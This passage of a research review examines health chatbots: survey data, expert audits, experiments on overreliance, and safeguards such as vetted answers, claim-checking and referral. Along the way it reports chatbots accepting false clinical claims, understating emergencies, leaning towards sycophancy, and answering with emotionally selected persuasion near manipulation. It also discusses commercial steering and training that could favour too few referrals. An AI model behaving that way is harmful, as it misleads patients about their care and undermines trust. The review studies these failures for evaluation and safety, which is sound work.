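These experiments were not about health, but people rarely get quick feedback on health advice. A cold gets better whether or not the advice was good, and a person who skips a screening test may not learn for years that this was a mistake.

A chatbot can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants had access to AI advice that was usually wrong. They almost stopped answering "I don't know", even when they had an incentive to be accurate. When nothing was at stake, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given wrong answers where they would otherwise have been right. Because the researchers used mostly wrong advice, the fall in accuracy doesn't show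 how an ordinary chatbot would affect people. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more worrying for health, because uncertainty often prompts people to call a nurse.

People may also check facts less when they have a chatbot. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which people with access to AI did less fact-checking when answering medical questions, and did worse. Yazan and colleagues also cite controlled experiments in which people were about equally accurate with an LLM and with web search, so the disadvantage doesn't appear in every task.

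### Who is most at risk?

Habitual users of AI may be less sensitive to its mistakes. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) ran randomised experiments with 338 American business students and 563 online workers. Participants saw a patient's original hospital discharge instructions beside a GPT-4o version that was either faithful or contained errors in three places. On average, they trusted the faithful version more. But the more someone reported depending on AI in daily life, the less the errors affected their trust, even though the correct text was on the same page.

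The researchers randomised the errors but could only measure dependency, so people who depend on AI may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read. The experiments also measured trust and didn't ask participants to make a decision. Denecke and Gabarron found no significant link between trust and earlier use of chatbots for medical advice. This may be compatible with the result on dependency, because someone who has used a chatbot for health once or twice isn't necessarily dependent on AI. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, while frequent users changed theirs less. Trust and habit therefore seem to be a better guide to who is at risk than experience with AI alone.

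Low health literacy could plausibly make people easier to mislead, but the evidence is weak. Denecke and Gabarron found no association between health literacy and trust. They measured literacy only by asking people how confident they were in understanding health information, and just six of the 115 reported a lack of confidence. Six people are too few to show whether those who struggle with health information are more easily misled.

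Training offers some protection against wrong AI advice, according to an experiment in education. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and laypeople judged tutoring situations with suggestions from an AI. When the AI gave only a verdict and that verdict was wrong, tutors got the answer wrong 66% of the time and laypeople 75.5%. When the AI gave written reasons instead, the two groups did not differ significantly. Even the tutors were often misled, so a health worker's training may not be enough to catch a chatbot's errors.

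Urgency could make people more careful or leave them no time to check. Denecke and Gabarron's participants rejected the wrong advice about heartburn most often (77%) and the wrong advice about chest pain much less often (42%). These figures don't fit well with the paper's suggestion that bad advice is easier to detect for widely feared problems such as chest pain than for heartburn. Each problem had only one wrong answer, so the wording of that answer may have mattered more than the danger. No participant was actually in pain or caring for a feverish child.

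### Written scenarios and real choices

All the randomised experiments above used prepared cases, questions or texts. Bean's and Kopka's participants decided where a patient should go but didn't act on the decision. Shekar's and Denecke's participants reported what they would do, and Ahmed's only rated their trust. People with real symptoms know more about them than any scenario could include and have a stronger reason to get the answer right, but they may also be frightened or hoping for reassurance.

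Field trials such as the one on HPV vaccination in Chinese schools recorded what people did, but the researchers did not design them to test whether people would follow wrong advice.

*More than Decision Support* (2026) gets closer to real decisions by following patients as they used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Qwen for their own health. The patients kept a diary of why they asked, what the chatbot wrote, how it made them feel and how its advice differed from a doctor's. These diaries can show how people use chatbots when seeking care, but without a comparison group, the study can't show whether they would have chosen better or worse alone.

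Researchers could randomly offer people with new symptoms either a chatbot or the usual sources, then have doctors judge whether each person sought the right care in time. Bean and colleagues recommend moving towards such realistic tests only after LLMs have succeeded with written scenarios.

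## Audits of deployed health chatbots and surveys of their users

About a third of American adults now ask chatbots about health, and 14% of recent users told Gallup that the advice had led them to skip a visit to a clinician. When researchers tested chatbots on subjects where misinformation is common, many of the answers were wrong, although those about vaccines were among the best. The number of people harmed is hard to estimate from this because the surveys don't record whether the advice was right, and the audits test chatbots' answers without tracking whether anyone follows them.

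### How many people ask

The newest survey is by Pew Research Center, which questioned 3,488 US adults in June 2026. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The most common reason was to get information quickly (28%). About a quarter of adults used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, 22% used them because they are cheap or free, and 18% used them for subjects they felt uncomfortable talking about. A chatbot helped 15% decide whether to see a doctor.

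In three other surveys, the share was between 25% and 32%. KFF, a health policy research organisation, ran two of them, asking about the past year in one (KFF, 2026) and about monthly use in the other (KFF, 2026). *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports the third, which Gallup ran with West Health, a group of non-profit organisations.

| Survey | Date | US adults surveyed | What it counted | Share |
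|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Health-Gallup | October to December 2025 | Over 5,500 | Had used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF | February to March 2026 | 1,343 | Had done so in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | May 2026 | 2,480 | Did so at least monthly | 29% |
| Pew | June 2026 | 3,488 | Used a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

The questions were too different for the table to show a trend. For example, comparing the figures directly would imply that nearly everyone who had used AI for health in the past year also did so every month, which is unlikely. KFF's monthly figure can be compared with its June 2024 figure of 17%. Some of the growth since then reflects wider use of chatbots in general. In August 2024, 33% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they had ever used a chatbot, and in June 2026, 51% said they use one.

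All these figures may be too low, because many search engines now put an AI summary above their results. In KFF's March poll, 68% of adults had looked up health information with a search engine in the past year, and some of them probably read AI-written answers without counting this as using AI.

According to KFF, OpenAI reports that more than 40 million people a day seek health information from ChatGPT. This figure counts daily users, so it can't be compared with the survey percentages.

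Companies have responded to this demand. KFF's *Health Information and Trust* (2026) counted five technology companies that had launched consumer health tools since the start of the year. One of these tools, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, came out in January and can analyse a person's medical records and smartwatch data. Anthropic offers similar features in Claude. Associated Press' *What to know before asking an AI chatbot for health advice* reports that both companies say people shouldn't use these programs to diagnose medical conditions. However, diagnosis is one of the main reasons people gave Pew for using chatbots.

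### Trust depends on how the question is asked

In KFF's March poll, 69% of people who had used AI for their physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of people who hadn't. Recent users surveyed by Gallup were much less trusting. A third trusted the information, a third distrusted it, and a third neither trusted nor distrusted it. Only 4% trusted it strongly.

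Question wording probably explains much of this disagreement. Someone who trusts a chatbot "a fair amount" could easily choose a neutral answer when there is one. The gap between users and non-users in KFF's poll is also hard to interpret, because good experiences may build trust, or people who already trust AI may be more likely to use it.

Many people use health information that they don't consider especially accurate. In Pew's June survey, 47% of those who used chatbots for health found the information extremely or very helpful, and 5% found it unhelpful. But in an earlier Pew survey, only 18% of users rated it extremely or very accurate, according to Healthcare Dive. A roughly right answer may be enough for a parent deciding what to ask the paediatrician tomorrow.

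In May, 56% of adults told KFF they were confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot, as did 69% of monthly users. Some of them are probably overconfident, since people in experiments often failed to recognise poor medical answers.

### Skipped visits

Most people who ask a chatbot about health also see clinicians. Among people Gallup surveyed who had asked AI about health in the past 30 days, 59% had used it for research before seeing a doctor and 56% afterwards. Nearly half of users said it had made them more confident when talking to a provider. In KFF's March poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Many of the other 42% may have had no need to.

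In a Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said that in the past 30 days they had skipped a visit to a provider because of what AI told them. Raynes and Maese estimate that this represents 14 million adults.

The estimate of 14 million is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. The 25% who had ever used AI for health represent just over 66 million adults, according to West Health (2026), and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. An estimate of 14 million would require about 100 million recent users. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* gives a sample of 2,407 for this question, which is over 40% of everyone surveyed, so the question seems to have gone to more people than the 25%. Perhaps some remembered reading AI summaries in a web search only when the survey listed them as an example. The 14% is safer to quote than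 the 14 million.

Skipping a doctor's visit on a chatbot's advice saves time and money if the illness is a cold but could be fatal if it is pneumonia, and the survey counts both cases the same way. Whether the result is good or bad also depends on what people would have done without the chatbot, and for many of the poorer users the realistic alternative was no advice at all. In households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% of recent users had turned to AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

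In the same survey, 11% of recent users said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. This figure omits users who did not notice that advice was unsafe, and it may include some who mistook safe advice for unsafe.

### What auditors asked and what they got back

In an audit, researchers ask a chatbot questions and have experts grade the replies. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues' audit, one of the most widely reported, appeared in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, but they collected the answers in February 2025. According to HealthDay (2026), they asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions on each of five subjects, and two experts rated each of the 250 answers. The experts judged 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, or 49.6% in total.

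Tiller's team deliberately chose questions that attract misinformation to stress-test the models, so that total doesn't mean that chatbots get half of all health questions wrong. Accuracy was much higher in Penn State's test of everyday questions. The results also varied widely by subject. Answers about vaccines and cancer were better than average, and those about athletic performance and nutrition were the worst.

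The weak answers on nutrition matter because people often ask about it. Among the recent users Gallup surveyed, 59% had asked AI about nutrition or exercise, slightly more than had asked about physical symptoms. Bad diet advice probably reaches more people than bad cancer advice, though it is usually less dangerous.

Tiller told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Is a chatbot your doctor?*, 2026) that some of the advice would probably harm anyone who followed it. The newspaper reports that one in five of the wrong answers was dangerous in this way. According to HealthDay's figures, about two in five of the problematic answers were in the worst category, so either the two accounts use different definitions or the newspaper mistook a share of all answers for a share of the wrong ones. Users would also have struggled to check the answers, because no chatbot gave a fully accurate list of references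 and some references were invented.

A much larger study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in January 2026, tested whether models would accept false medical claims in their prompts. The researchers ran more than 3.4 million prompts through 20 models. Some prompts came from public forums and social media, some were real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, and others were invented cases that physicians had approved. According to Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*, the models accepted the false claims about a third of the time.

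Models accepted about 9% of false claims written in casual language but 46% of those in clinical language, such as a discharge note telling patients with a bleeding oesophagus to drink cold milk every day. They accepted fewer false claims when the claims came with a poor argument, such as that everyone knows a treatment works. Mahmud Omar, one of the researchers, thinks models have learned to associate clinical language with authority and don't check whether the claim is true.

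Few patients will receive a discharge note with a dangerous error, so we can infer little about ordinary use from the 46% figure. But the weakness matters for products that invite people to upload their records, because a chatbot that explains a mistaken note in plain language may make the mistake more convincing. In KFF's March poll, 41% of those who had used AI for health had entered personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes.

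A team at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, used written medical scenarios to test chatbots' advice about urgency. The chatbots treated 52% of the emergencies as less serious than they were. In one case, a chatbot did not send a patient with a life-threatening complication of diabetes to the emergency department. In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said that ChatGPT got textbook emergencies right. The problem therefore seems to be with less typical cases, where patients most need help to see the danger.

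ChatGPT Health has also given inconsistent results. The *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave it data from his Apple Watch and asked it to grade his heart health from A to F. It gave him an F, and then a different grade each time he uploaded the same data. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that Fowler's own doctor and the cardiologist Eric Topol both thought the F was badly wrong. This is one man's experience, but grades that change each time for the same data can't be a reliable measure of his heart health.

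Experts told Newsday that chatbot versions released after Tiller's study began can be more accurate, though they still make mistakes. Researchers would have to repeat the 2025 questions on current models to find out how much they have improved. Two tests from autumn 2026, one of a government chatbot and one of ChatGPT, were too informal to measure this, but they show how much an answer can depend on who runs the chatbot and which sources it follows.

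### A government chatbot that cites only the government

The White House launched America.gov, a website with an AI chatbot, on 29 September 2026, promising answers "only from official government sources". *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the site was developed with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceX's Grok. On the day of the launch, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a conference that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

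In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Céline Gounder (2026), a doctor and CBS News's medical correspondent, describes asking the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects. It got some right and some wrong. Gounder points out that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC.

Relying on official sources is normally a sensible way to keep a chatbot accurate, but it fails when the sources are wrong. In November 2025, the CDC changed its website to suggest that vaccines may cause autism (described angrily in Techdirt's *Clown Show*, 2025), although the best available evidence shows that they don't. *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (Yandell, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was still making false and misleading claims about autism and vaccination on television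 the following August. A chatbot that follows only official sources can repeat such an error, and an auditor who checked its answers only against those sources would mark them correct.

The same rule can also make a chatbot contradict the people who run it. President Trump claimed in August that the United States was requiring "72 jabs" for children. Legum found that America.gov rejected this claim, explaining that the CDC issues guidance for clinicians and that combination vaccines protect against several diseases with fewer injections.

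Some of the chatbot's other answers changed within hours. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) reports that it stopped answering questions about who won the 2020 election while Trump was still speaking at the launch. According to Legum, it gave figures on grocery prices in the morning, refused to discuss them in the afternoon and answered questions about them again in the evening. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether officials had deliberately changed the chatbot's settings.

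None of these changes concerned health, but an operator could alter a chatbot's answers about vaccines just as quickly, and a parent who asked only once could not notice the change. An audit of such a chatbot is therefore reliable only for the day it took place.

Commercial chatbots also refer users to official agencies, though how they do so has changed over time. According to KFF, ChatGPT in 2023 named agencies such as the CDC only in response to questions about COVID-19 or vaccines. For other questions, it usually told people to consult trusted sources without naming any. The company that runs a chatbot can adjust how much weight the chatbot gives each source, and users rarely learn of these adjustments.

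### ChatGPT and a parent who doesn't want the vaccine

*CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) describes an informal test of what ChatGPT would tell a parent hesitant about vaccination. Staff at the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics (CHIBE) asked questions such as whether the vaccine causes autism and whether healthy food can protect a child from measles. Pennsylvania had recorded more than 1,000 measles cases by early October 2026, more than any other state that year.

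ChatGPT strongly recommended vaccination. It explained that two doses are 97% effective, that the vaccine does not cause autism and that no diet gives comparable protection. Vaccines were already one of the strongest subjects in Tiller's audit, so these good answers aren't evidence of progress since 2025. The centre did not score the replies or report which version of ChatGPT it used.

The staff also tried to get ChatGPT to side with a parent who had decided against vaccination. This was a small test of sycophancy, which Tiller's team partly blamed for the bad answers in its audit. When the staff asked what to tell a doctor in support of the decision, ChatGPT suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to help prepare questions. It found a Philadelphia practice that accepts unvaccinated children, but said the practice would not necessarily sign exemptions.

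Resistance like this can go too far. When the staff asked for the main papers on the vaccine's health risks, ChatGPT said it would separate real side effects from findings that later research had contradicted, but it listed no papers. Some parents who ask this want evidence to use against the vaccine, but others want to know about a genuine rare reaction, and this response would not help them. Parents who notice the omission might reasonably suspect that the chatbot is hiding something.

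The staff then asked for help persuading a sceptical relative. ChatGPT suggested, among other things, a "regret test", in which the relative imagines a vaccinated child with a sore arm and an unvaccinated child who becomes seriously ill with measles. ChatGPT wrote that the serious illness was the less likely outcome, and elsewhere that the vaccine can occasionally cause a seizure with fever. The test itself still compares a mild result of vaccination with a severe result of refusing it. This gives the relative a relevant reason to vaccinate, but the reason is selected for its emotional effect, so the test is near the border between honest persuasion and manipulation.

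A few conversations can't establish how sycophantic a chatbot is. A better test would ask the same question many times, sometimes as a neutral parent and sometimes as one who is frightened or already convinced, and compare the facts in the answers. The Penn questions also contained little emotion, and in Ibrahim's study the warm models made more errors when users expressed emotion.

In KFF's polling on vaccine myths, adults who use AI or social media for health information at least weekly were more likely than others to believe false claims about vaccines. People without a health care provider they trust were also more likely to believe them, and they may turn to AI because they have nobody else to ask. People who already distrust vaccines may also look for information outside the clinic. The poll can't separate these explanations from the effect of chatbots' answers, so it doesn't show that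 chatbots mislead people.

In the same KFF poll, few adults were certain that any of the four myths they were asked about was true, and at least half consistently answered "probably true" or "probably false". These unsure adults resemble the undecided people whose beliefs chatbots shifted in the conspiracy experiments, which suggests that a chatbot could influence many of them in either direction.

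### Products for sale in the conversation

A company that earns money when users buy something has a reason to steer them towards a purchase. ChatGPT already lets people buy products without leaving the conversation, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's now lets you make purchases without leaving the chat*. That report isn't about health, but someone who asks about poor sleep could get accurate information about a supplement and a button to buy it, and never read that a regular bedtime might work as well.

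An audit that only checks facts would find nothing wrong with this answer. To detect the bias, an auditor would have to ask the same question with and without the shopping feature and compare how often the chatbot recommends a product. Sales figures alone could fail to reveal the bias, because a chatbot can change people's preferences without increasing sales, as in DeepMind's supplement experiment.

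### From a wrong answer to a harmed patient

Auditors usually write clear questions that include the relevant details. Real users often leave some of these out, as they did in Bean's trial, so an audit can make a chatbot look safer than it is. An audit can also make a chatbot look more dangerous than it is if the questions are harder than those users usually ask, or if users would have recognised the bad advice and ignored it. Experiments have shown that people follow some wrong advice, but none of these audits recorded whether anyone believed or acted on the graded answers.

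Researchers can't estimate how many people get poor answers by multiplying an audit's error rate by the number of users, because most users don't ask the trick questions used in the audit. If half of a chatbot's answers to those questions are poor and 40 million people a day ask it about health, it doesn't follow that 20 million get poor answers. We also don't know whether the 14% who skipped a visit had been given poor answers, because nobody checked what the chatbot had told them. To link poor answers to missed care, researchers would need the actual conversations of people who agreed to share them, a clinician's judgement of each answer, and a later record of whether each person got the care they needed.

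## Tests of safeguards for accuracy and independent judgement

A health chatbot can give false information, manipulate people with information that may be true, or give a wrong answer that people accept too readily. Developers' best tools are for preventing false information, since they can limit a chatbot to answers that experts have checked. Their tools against manipulation are much weaker. The usual remedies for overreliance, such as source links and warnings, have had little effect in tests because most people ignore them.

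### Answers that experts check in advance

The strictest design lets people ask anything but answers only with approved text. South Africa's health department uses it in MomConnect, a messaging service for pregnant women and new mothers. According to *Why "Ask A Question"?* by IDinsight, the non-profit organisation that developed the question-matching software, the department and a partner wrote "content cards" for the most common questions, which health professionals vetted and the government approved. When a woman asks a question, the software finds the card that best matches it instead of writing an answer, so it can't invent a dose.

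Checking every reply by hand would be expensive. IDinsight reported that MomConnect's users sent about 45,000 messages a month. If a nurse needed two minutes to check each reply, the work would take 1,500 hours a month, or roughly ten full-time nurses. A card needs checking once, then again only when the medical advice changes.

The software can still choose the wrong card, and some questions have no card. A woman who asks about an unusual combination of medicines might get a correct answer to a different question. Approved text can also be wrong, as the CDC's web page on vaccines and autism was.

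The University of Maryland's HPV chatbot is meant to be more flexible. According to Maryland Today's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence*, LLMs help draft a large set of possible replies, which experts then vet. The chatbot analyses what a parent types and picks the most suitable approved reply. Philip Resnik, one of the researchers, calls this a "middle ground" between rigid scripts and the "wild west" of open-ended text. After the planned online comparison with a CDC pamphlet, the team intends to run a second randomised trial in Baltimore clinics, including paediatricians' offices.

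*Chatbot for the Return of Positive Genetic Screening Results* describes another way to combine scripts with an LLM. A fixed script gives every patient with a positive result for hereditary cancer risk the key information they need, and an LLM answers open-ended questions that the script doesn't cover. This means the LLM writes its own answers to the most complicated questions, where mistakes are probably most likely. The Maryland design avoids this risk because experts have read every sentence that parents see.

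Users may not notice that a chatbot is restricted. Woebot Health, which makes a mental health chatbot, compared a rule-based version with one that used generative AI, and most people in both groups believed they had the generative one. But restrictions may be easier to notice when questions are specific. A general reply about low mood can suit many people, but a parent who asks about one vaccine ingredient would quickly notice an answer about something else.

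A looser design, retrieval-augmented generation, has an LLM search a collection of documents and write its own answer from what it finds. *Japanese-Language AI Agent System for Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Infoveillance and Public Communication* reports a test of such a chatbot on 139 question-and-answer pairs from conversations that three volunteers simulated by playing different characters. The chatbot's answers averaged 4.90 out of 5 for correctness but 4.50 for references. Fourteen answers scored 3 or lower for references, compared with two for correctness. A parent who tried to check a correct answer could therefore open a source that didn't support it well. Three volunteers also can't produce the range of questions that thousands of worried parents would.

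### Checking claims and testing models before release

When an LLM writes its own replies, a second model can split each reply into separate claims and check them against trusted sources. Xu and colleagues did this after their HPV trial and found that 0.4% of claims were medically inaccurate. Even such a low rate adds up over a long conversation. If a chatbot makes 50 claims and each has a 0.4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

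1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

A check that runs before the reply appears makes the chatbot slower but can stop an error from reaching the parent, whereas a later check can only lead to a correction. Xu's check ran afterwards, so its results don't show how many errors an earlier check would stop. Telling the model to be accurate is easier than checking its replies. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, false claims were much rarer with that instruction but still occurred.

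Clinicians can read a sample of conversations to find errors that both models miss. Sampling works well for common errors but poorly for rare ones. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, a clinician who reads 100 at random has about a 10% chance of finding one.

Developers can also test a model before anyone uses it. In March 2026, Siebielec and Raciborski (2026) asked four chatbots 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination for *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*. Gemini answered 98% correctly and ChatGPT 86%. A health service can therefore avoid some errors by comparing models on its own subject before choosing one.

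Chatbots' accuracy can also vary by language. *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* reports a test of 13 models on 1,886 questions about 14 vaccines. The models averaged 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese. Some of this gap may come from the questions, since 71% were in English and the sets in the other languages were much smaller and may have been harder. Newer flagship models had higher odds of answering correctly than older ones (odds ratio 1.57). Asking the models to reason step by step before answering may sound careful, but it lowered their odds of answering correctly (odds ratio 0.79).

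Bean's trial showed that high test scores don't guarantee good results with the public. These tests also measure only accuracy, so a model could answer all 1,886 questions correctly and still appeal to a parent's guilt.

### True statements that mislead or put pressure on people

Fact-checking a chatbot's statements doesn't rule out manipulation, because a chatbot can mislead people by choosing which true statements to include. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vaccine raises children's risk of a rare reaction from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. It would be true to say that the vaccine doubles the risk, or that it causes one extra case for every 100,000 children. A chatbot could frighten parents by giving only the first statement, or steer them towards vaccination by leaving out the reaction altogether, without saying anything false in either case.

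True statements can also put pressure on someone. Suppose a mother tells a chatbot she wants to think about the HPV vaccine, and it replies that HPV can cause cancer. When she says she will ask her doctor, it reminds her about cancer again. By the fifth time, she may book an appointment just to make the reminders stop. The chatbot hasn't lied, but it has worn her down instead of giving her a new reason.

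*When Truth Misleads* (2026) describes a similar distinction in research on protecting people from misinformation. Some programmes prepare people for particular false claims, while others teach them to recognise techniques such as cherry-picking (selecting only the evidence that suits one side). A health chatbot likewise needs limits on the techniques it uses as well as checks on its claims.

A developer can ban tactics such as guilt and false urgency in the system prompt, or have a second model screen each reply for them. Screening is unreliable so far. The automated judge in Akbulut's experiments often disagreed with human raters on difficult replies, and a filter like it would let some guilt trips through and block some fair warnings, such as telling a parent that HPV can cause cancer. That fact may frighten the parent, but it is the main reason for the vaccine.

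Limits on what a chatbot does may be easier to enforce than limits on its tone. Software can stop a chatbot from raising vaccination again after a parent has declined, or from mentioning a deadline that isn't in the clinic's booking system. None of the trials described so far tested rules like these, so it's unknown how much manipulation they would prevent.

Another safeguard is to require every recommendation to include the main benefits and risks, in the same units and over the same period. This makes it harder to describe a benefit as "cuts the risk by half" but a harm as "one in 100,000". In *Can ChatGPT Counter Vaccine Hesitancy?*, two physicians judged GPT-3.5's answers to 15 common vaccine questions in October 2023. They found that the answers balanced pros and cons and encouraged people to talk to a health professional. However, GPT-3.5 had not been told to persuade, unlike the chatbots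 in the HPV trials, so the result doesn't show that a model would stay balanced under such instructions.

Giving both sides equal space doesn't by itself make a reply balanced. A chatbot that put the evidence that vaccines don't cause autism beside an equally long case that they do would mislead parents about how strong the evidence is. To avoid this problem, called false balance, someone has to judge the evidence, because a rule about the length or format of a reply can't.

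### Source links that people don't open

Links to sources let people check a chatbot's answers, but few people use them. In a six-question experiment, Yazan and colleagues instructed a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 to link to its sources every time, and each page also had a web search button. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. The chatbot's links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited.

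People still relied too much on the chatbot when they could search the web. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. People who knew more about AI got more answers right when the chatbot was wrong, even though they didn't check more often. They may have been better at judging what they found. If so, teaching people to weigh conflicting sources could help more than telling them to check. But this is only a correlation, and people who know more about AI may differ in other ways.

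People who searched may not have judged the chatbot's answer independently, because they saw it before searching. The researchers think many participants treated one source that agreed with it as enough confirmation. For health questions, this suggests asking people for their own view before showing them an answer, but the experiment didn't test that.

The paper's main finding about warmth also needs some care, because warmth seems to have increased agreement by a similar amount whether or not the chatbot was correct. When the chatbot was wrong, people's odds of agreeing with the warm version were about 2.1 times their odds of agreeing with the neutral one. When it was right, they were about 1.9 times as high, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth had no detectable effect on how often people found the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. Most of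 the questions were also unusual, as the researchers wrote them specifically to confuse chatbots.

*The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology that tested whether a chatbot's persona could get people to open its sources. The researchers gave 57 people a prepared conversation about coffee and heart health. One version of the chatbot was friendly and used emojis and jokes, while the other was formal and used statistics. One of the three replies in each conversation contained a factual error. Every reply linked to two pages with accurate information, so anyone who opened them could have found the mistake.

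Two-thirds of the participants (38 of 57) opened no links. People returned to the source pages more often with the friendly persona, but they did not open significantly more separate links. Their agreement with the chatbot, accuracy and trust also didn't differ significantly between the personas.

The effect also seemed to depend on health literacy, which is how well people can find, understand and use health information. People with low health literacy opened more links with the formal persona, while those with high health literacy opened more with the friendly one. Degachi and colleagues suggest that the formal replies may have been harder to understand, which led people with low health literacy to look for more information.

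These results are fragile because a few unusually active people could have produced the whole pattern. Four people opened source pages more than 20 times each, and together they made at least two-fifths of all the visits in the experiment. Only 17 participants had low health literacy, and they were split between two personas.

The researchers propose that a chatbot for people with low health literacy could sound friendly when it is confident and colder and more scientific when it isn't. This might lead users to check its answers more, but it would make the least certain answers the hardest to read for the people who already struggle most. It would also influence their trust through tone, when the chatbot could simply say it isn't sure.

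Unopened links may even increase overreliance. One participant was satisfied because the chatbot had provided links, but admitted, "I did not double check it". Others saw no point in leaving the chat, since they used chatbots to get everything in one place. Degachi and colleagues therefore suggest showing a short extract from the source when someone hovers over a link. A parent could then compare the answer with the source without opening another page.

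People who open a source can still make the wrong decision. Degachi and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which people who clicked on links made better decisions about when to rely on an LLM, but careful people may be more likely to click. In the Delft experiment, some people drew the wrong conclusion from correct information. One reasoned that because the chatbot had listed headache and fatigue as symptoms, dizziness must be one too.

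### Warnings, stated uncertainty and referral

A general warning that a chatbot can make mistakes probably does little. Degachi and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which people's trust changed with how assertively a chatbot wrote, but not with disclaimers about its limits. A likely reason is that the same disclaimer under every answer doesn't help people decide which answers to doubt.

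A statement of uncertainty about a particular answer is more useful than a general one, provided that the chatbot is less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. If it hedges about everything, people may start to ignore correct advice, and if it sounds sure when it is wrong, it makes overreliance worse. A health service can test this before release by comparing the chatbot's stated confidence with how often it is right. For example, answers it calls "very likely" should be correct far more often than those it calls "uncertain".

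People may answer less accurately with a chatbot than without AI, even when the chatbot states its uncertainty and they can search the web. This happened in a 2024 study of medical questions by Kim and colleagues, which varied how the chatbot expressed uncertainty. People who searched the web agreed with the chatbot less blindly and became more accurate, but they were still less accurate than people without AI.

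A prompt to verify works only if people act on it, and the mere cue in the Aida experiment made very little difference.

Referral to a person matters most when a mistake could be dangerous. MomConnect flags urgent questions and passes them to a live help desk. PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women in Kenya, works similarly. *Scaling health care access pregnant women and mothers using artificial intelligence*, from the Canadian development research funder IDRC, explains that the PROMPTS help desk automatically answers simple questions, such as what to eat during pregnancy, and connects the woman to a trained agent if the software detects something more serious.

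These systems can react only to what someone types. A woman who writes that she has a headache, but not that her vision is blurred, may get advice about rest when she could have pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. To judge a referral system, a health service needs to know how many urgent messages it missed, as well as how many it passed on. Referring everyone would avoid missed emergencies, but the help desk would have no time for the women who need it most.

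Companies may also have a reason to avoid referrals. Degachi and colleagues cite research by Luce Lupetti and colleagues in which people were less likely to describe a chatbot as competent when it referred to health professionals at a local hospital. Training a chatbot to get high ratings could therefore lead it to refer too few people.

### Training people to resist misinformation

The safeguards above change the chatbot or its answers. Researchers in Finland and Japan instead tried using a chatbot called Forty, which ran on GPT-4o, to prepare people for misinformation. They used a method called inoculation, in which people encounter a weak version of a misleading argument and practise refuting it.

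Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, recruited 65 people and analysed results from 61. The topics were exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. The chatbot, Forty, put forward a misconception, such as that daily brushing damages teeth, and asked the person to find evidence against it, usually without giving the answer. When one participant asked for sources, Forty replied that searching for them would make the person better at countering misinformation alone.

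Each participant completed four conditions, each on a different topic: talking with Forty, reading an accurate essay, writing their own refutations, and no preparation. In each condition, they then read a persuasive but misleading essay that misused references. Before and after each stage, they rated their certainty about a true statement on a 15-point scale.

| Preparation | Average fall in certainty after the misleading essay | Average fall from start to finish |
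|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 2.23 |
| Reading | 1.80 | 0.54 |
| Writing | 1.62 | 1.64 |
| Forty | 0.50 | 1.35 |

Forty did significantly better than no preparation on the main measure (middle column). Its advantage over reading and writing was significant only after the team adjusted for how far each person's certainty fell without preparation. The University of Oulu's *Research* news story of May 2026 leaves out this detail and reports that Forty worked better than both.

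The adjustment shouldn't have made a difference, because it subtracts the same number from a person's result with Forty and their result with reading, which leaves the gap between the two unchanged. The stronger result must therefore have another cause, perhaps the way the team removed outliers. Outliers may also explain why the table's two columns don't match. Averages for the separate topics imply that certainty fell by about 1.5 points after people talked with Forty, not 0.5. If the team removed some people whose certainty fell sharply, Forty would look more protective than it was.

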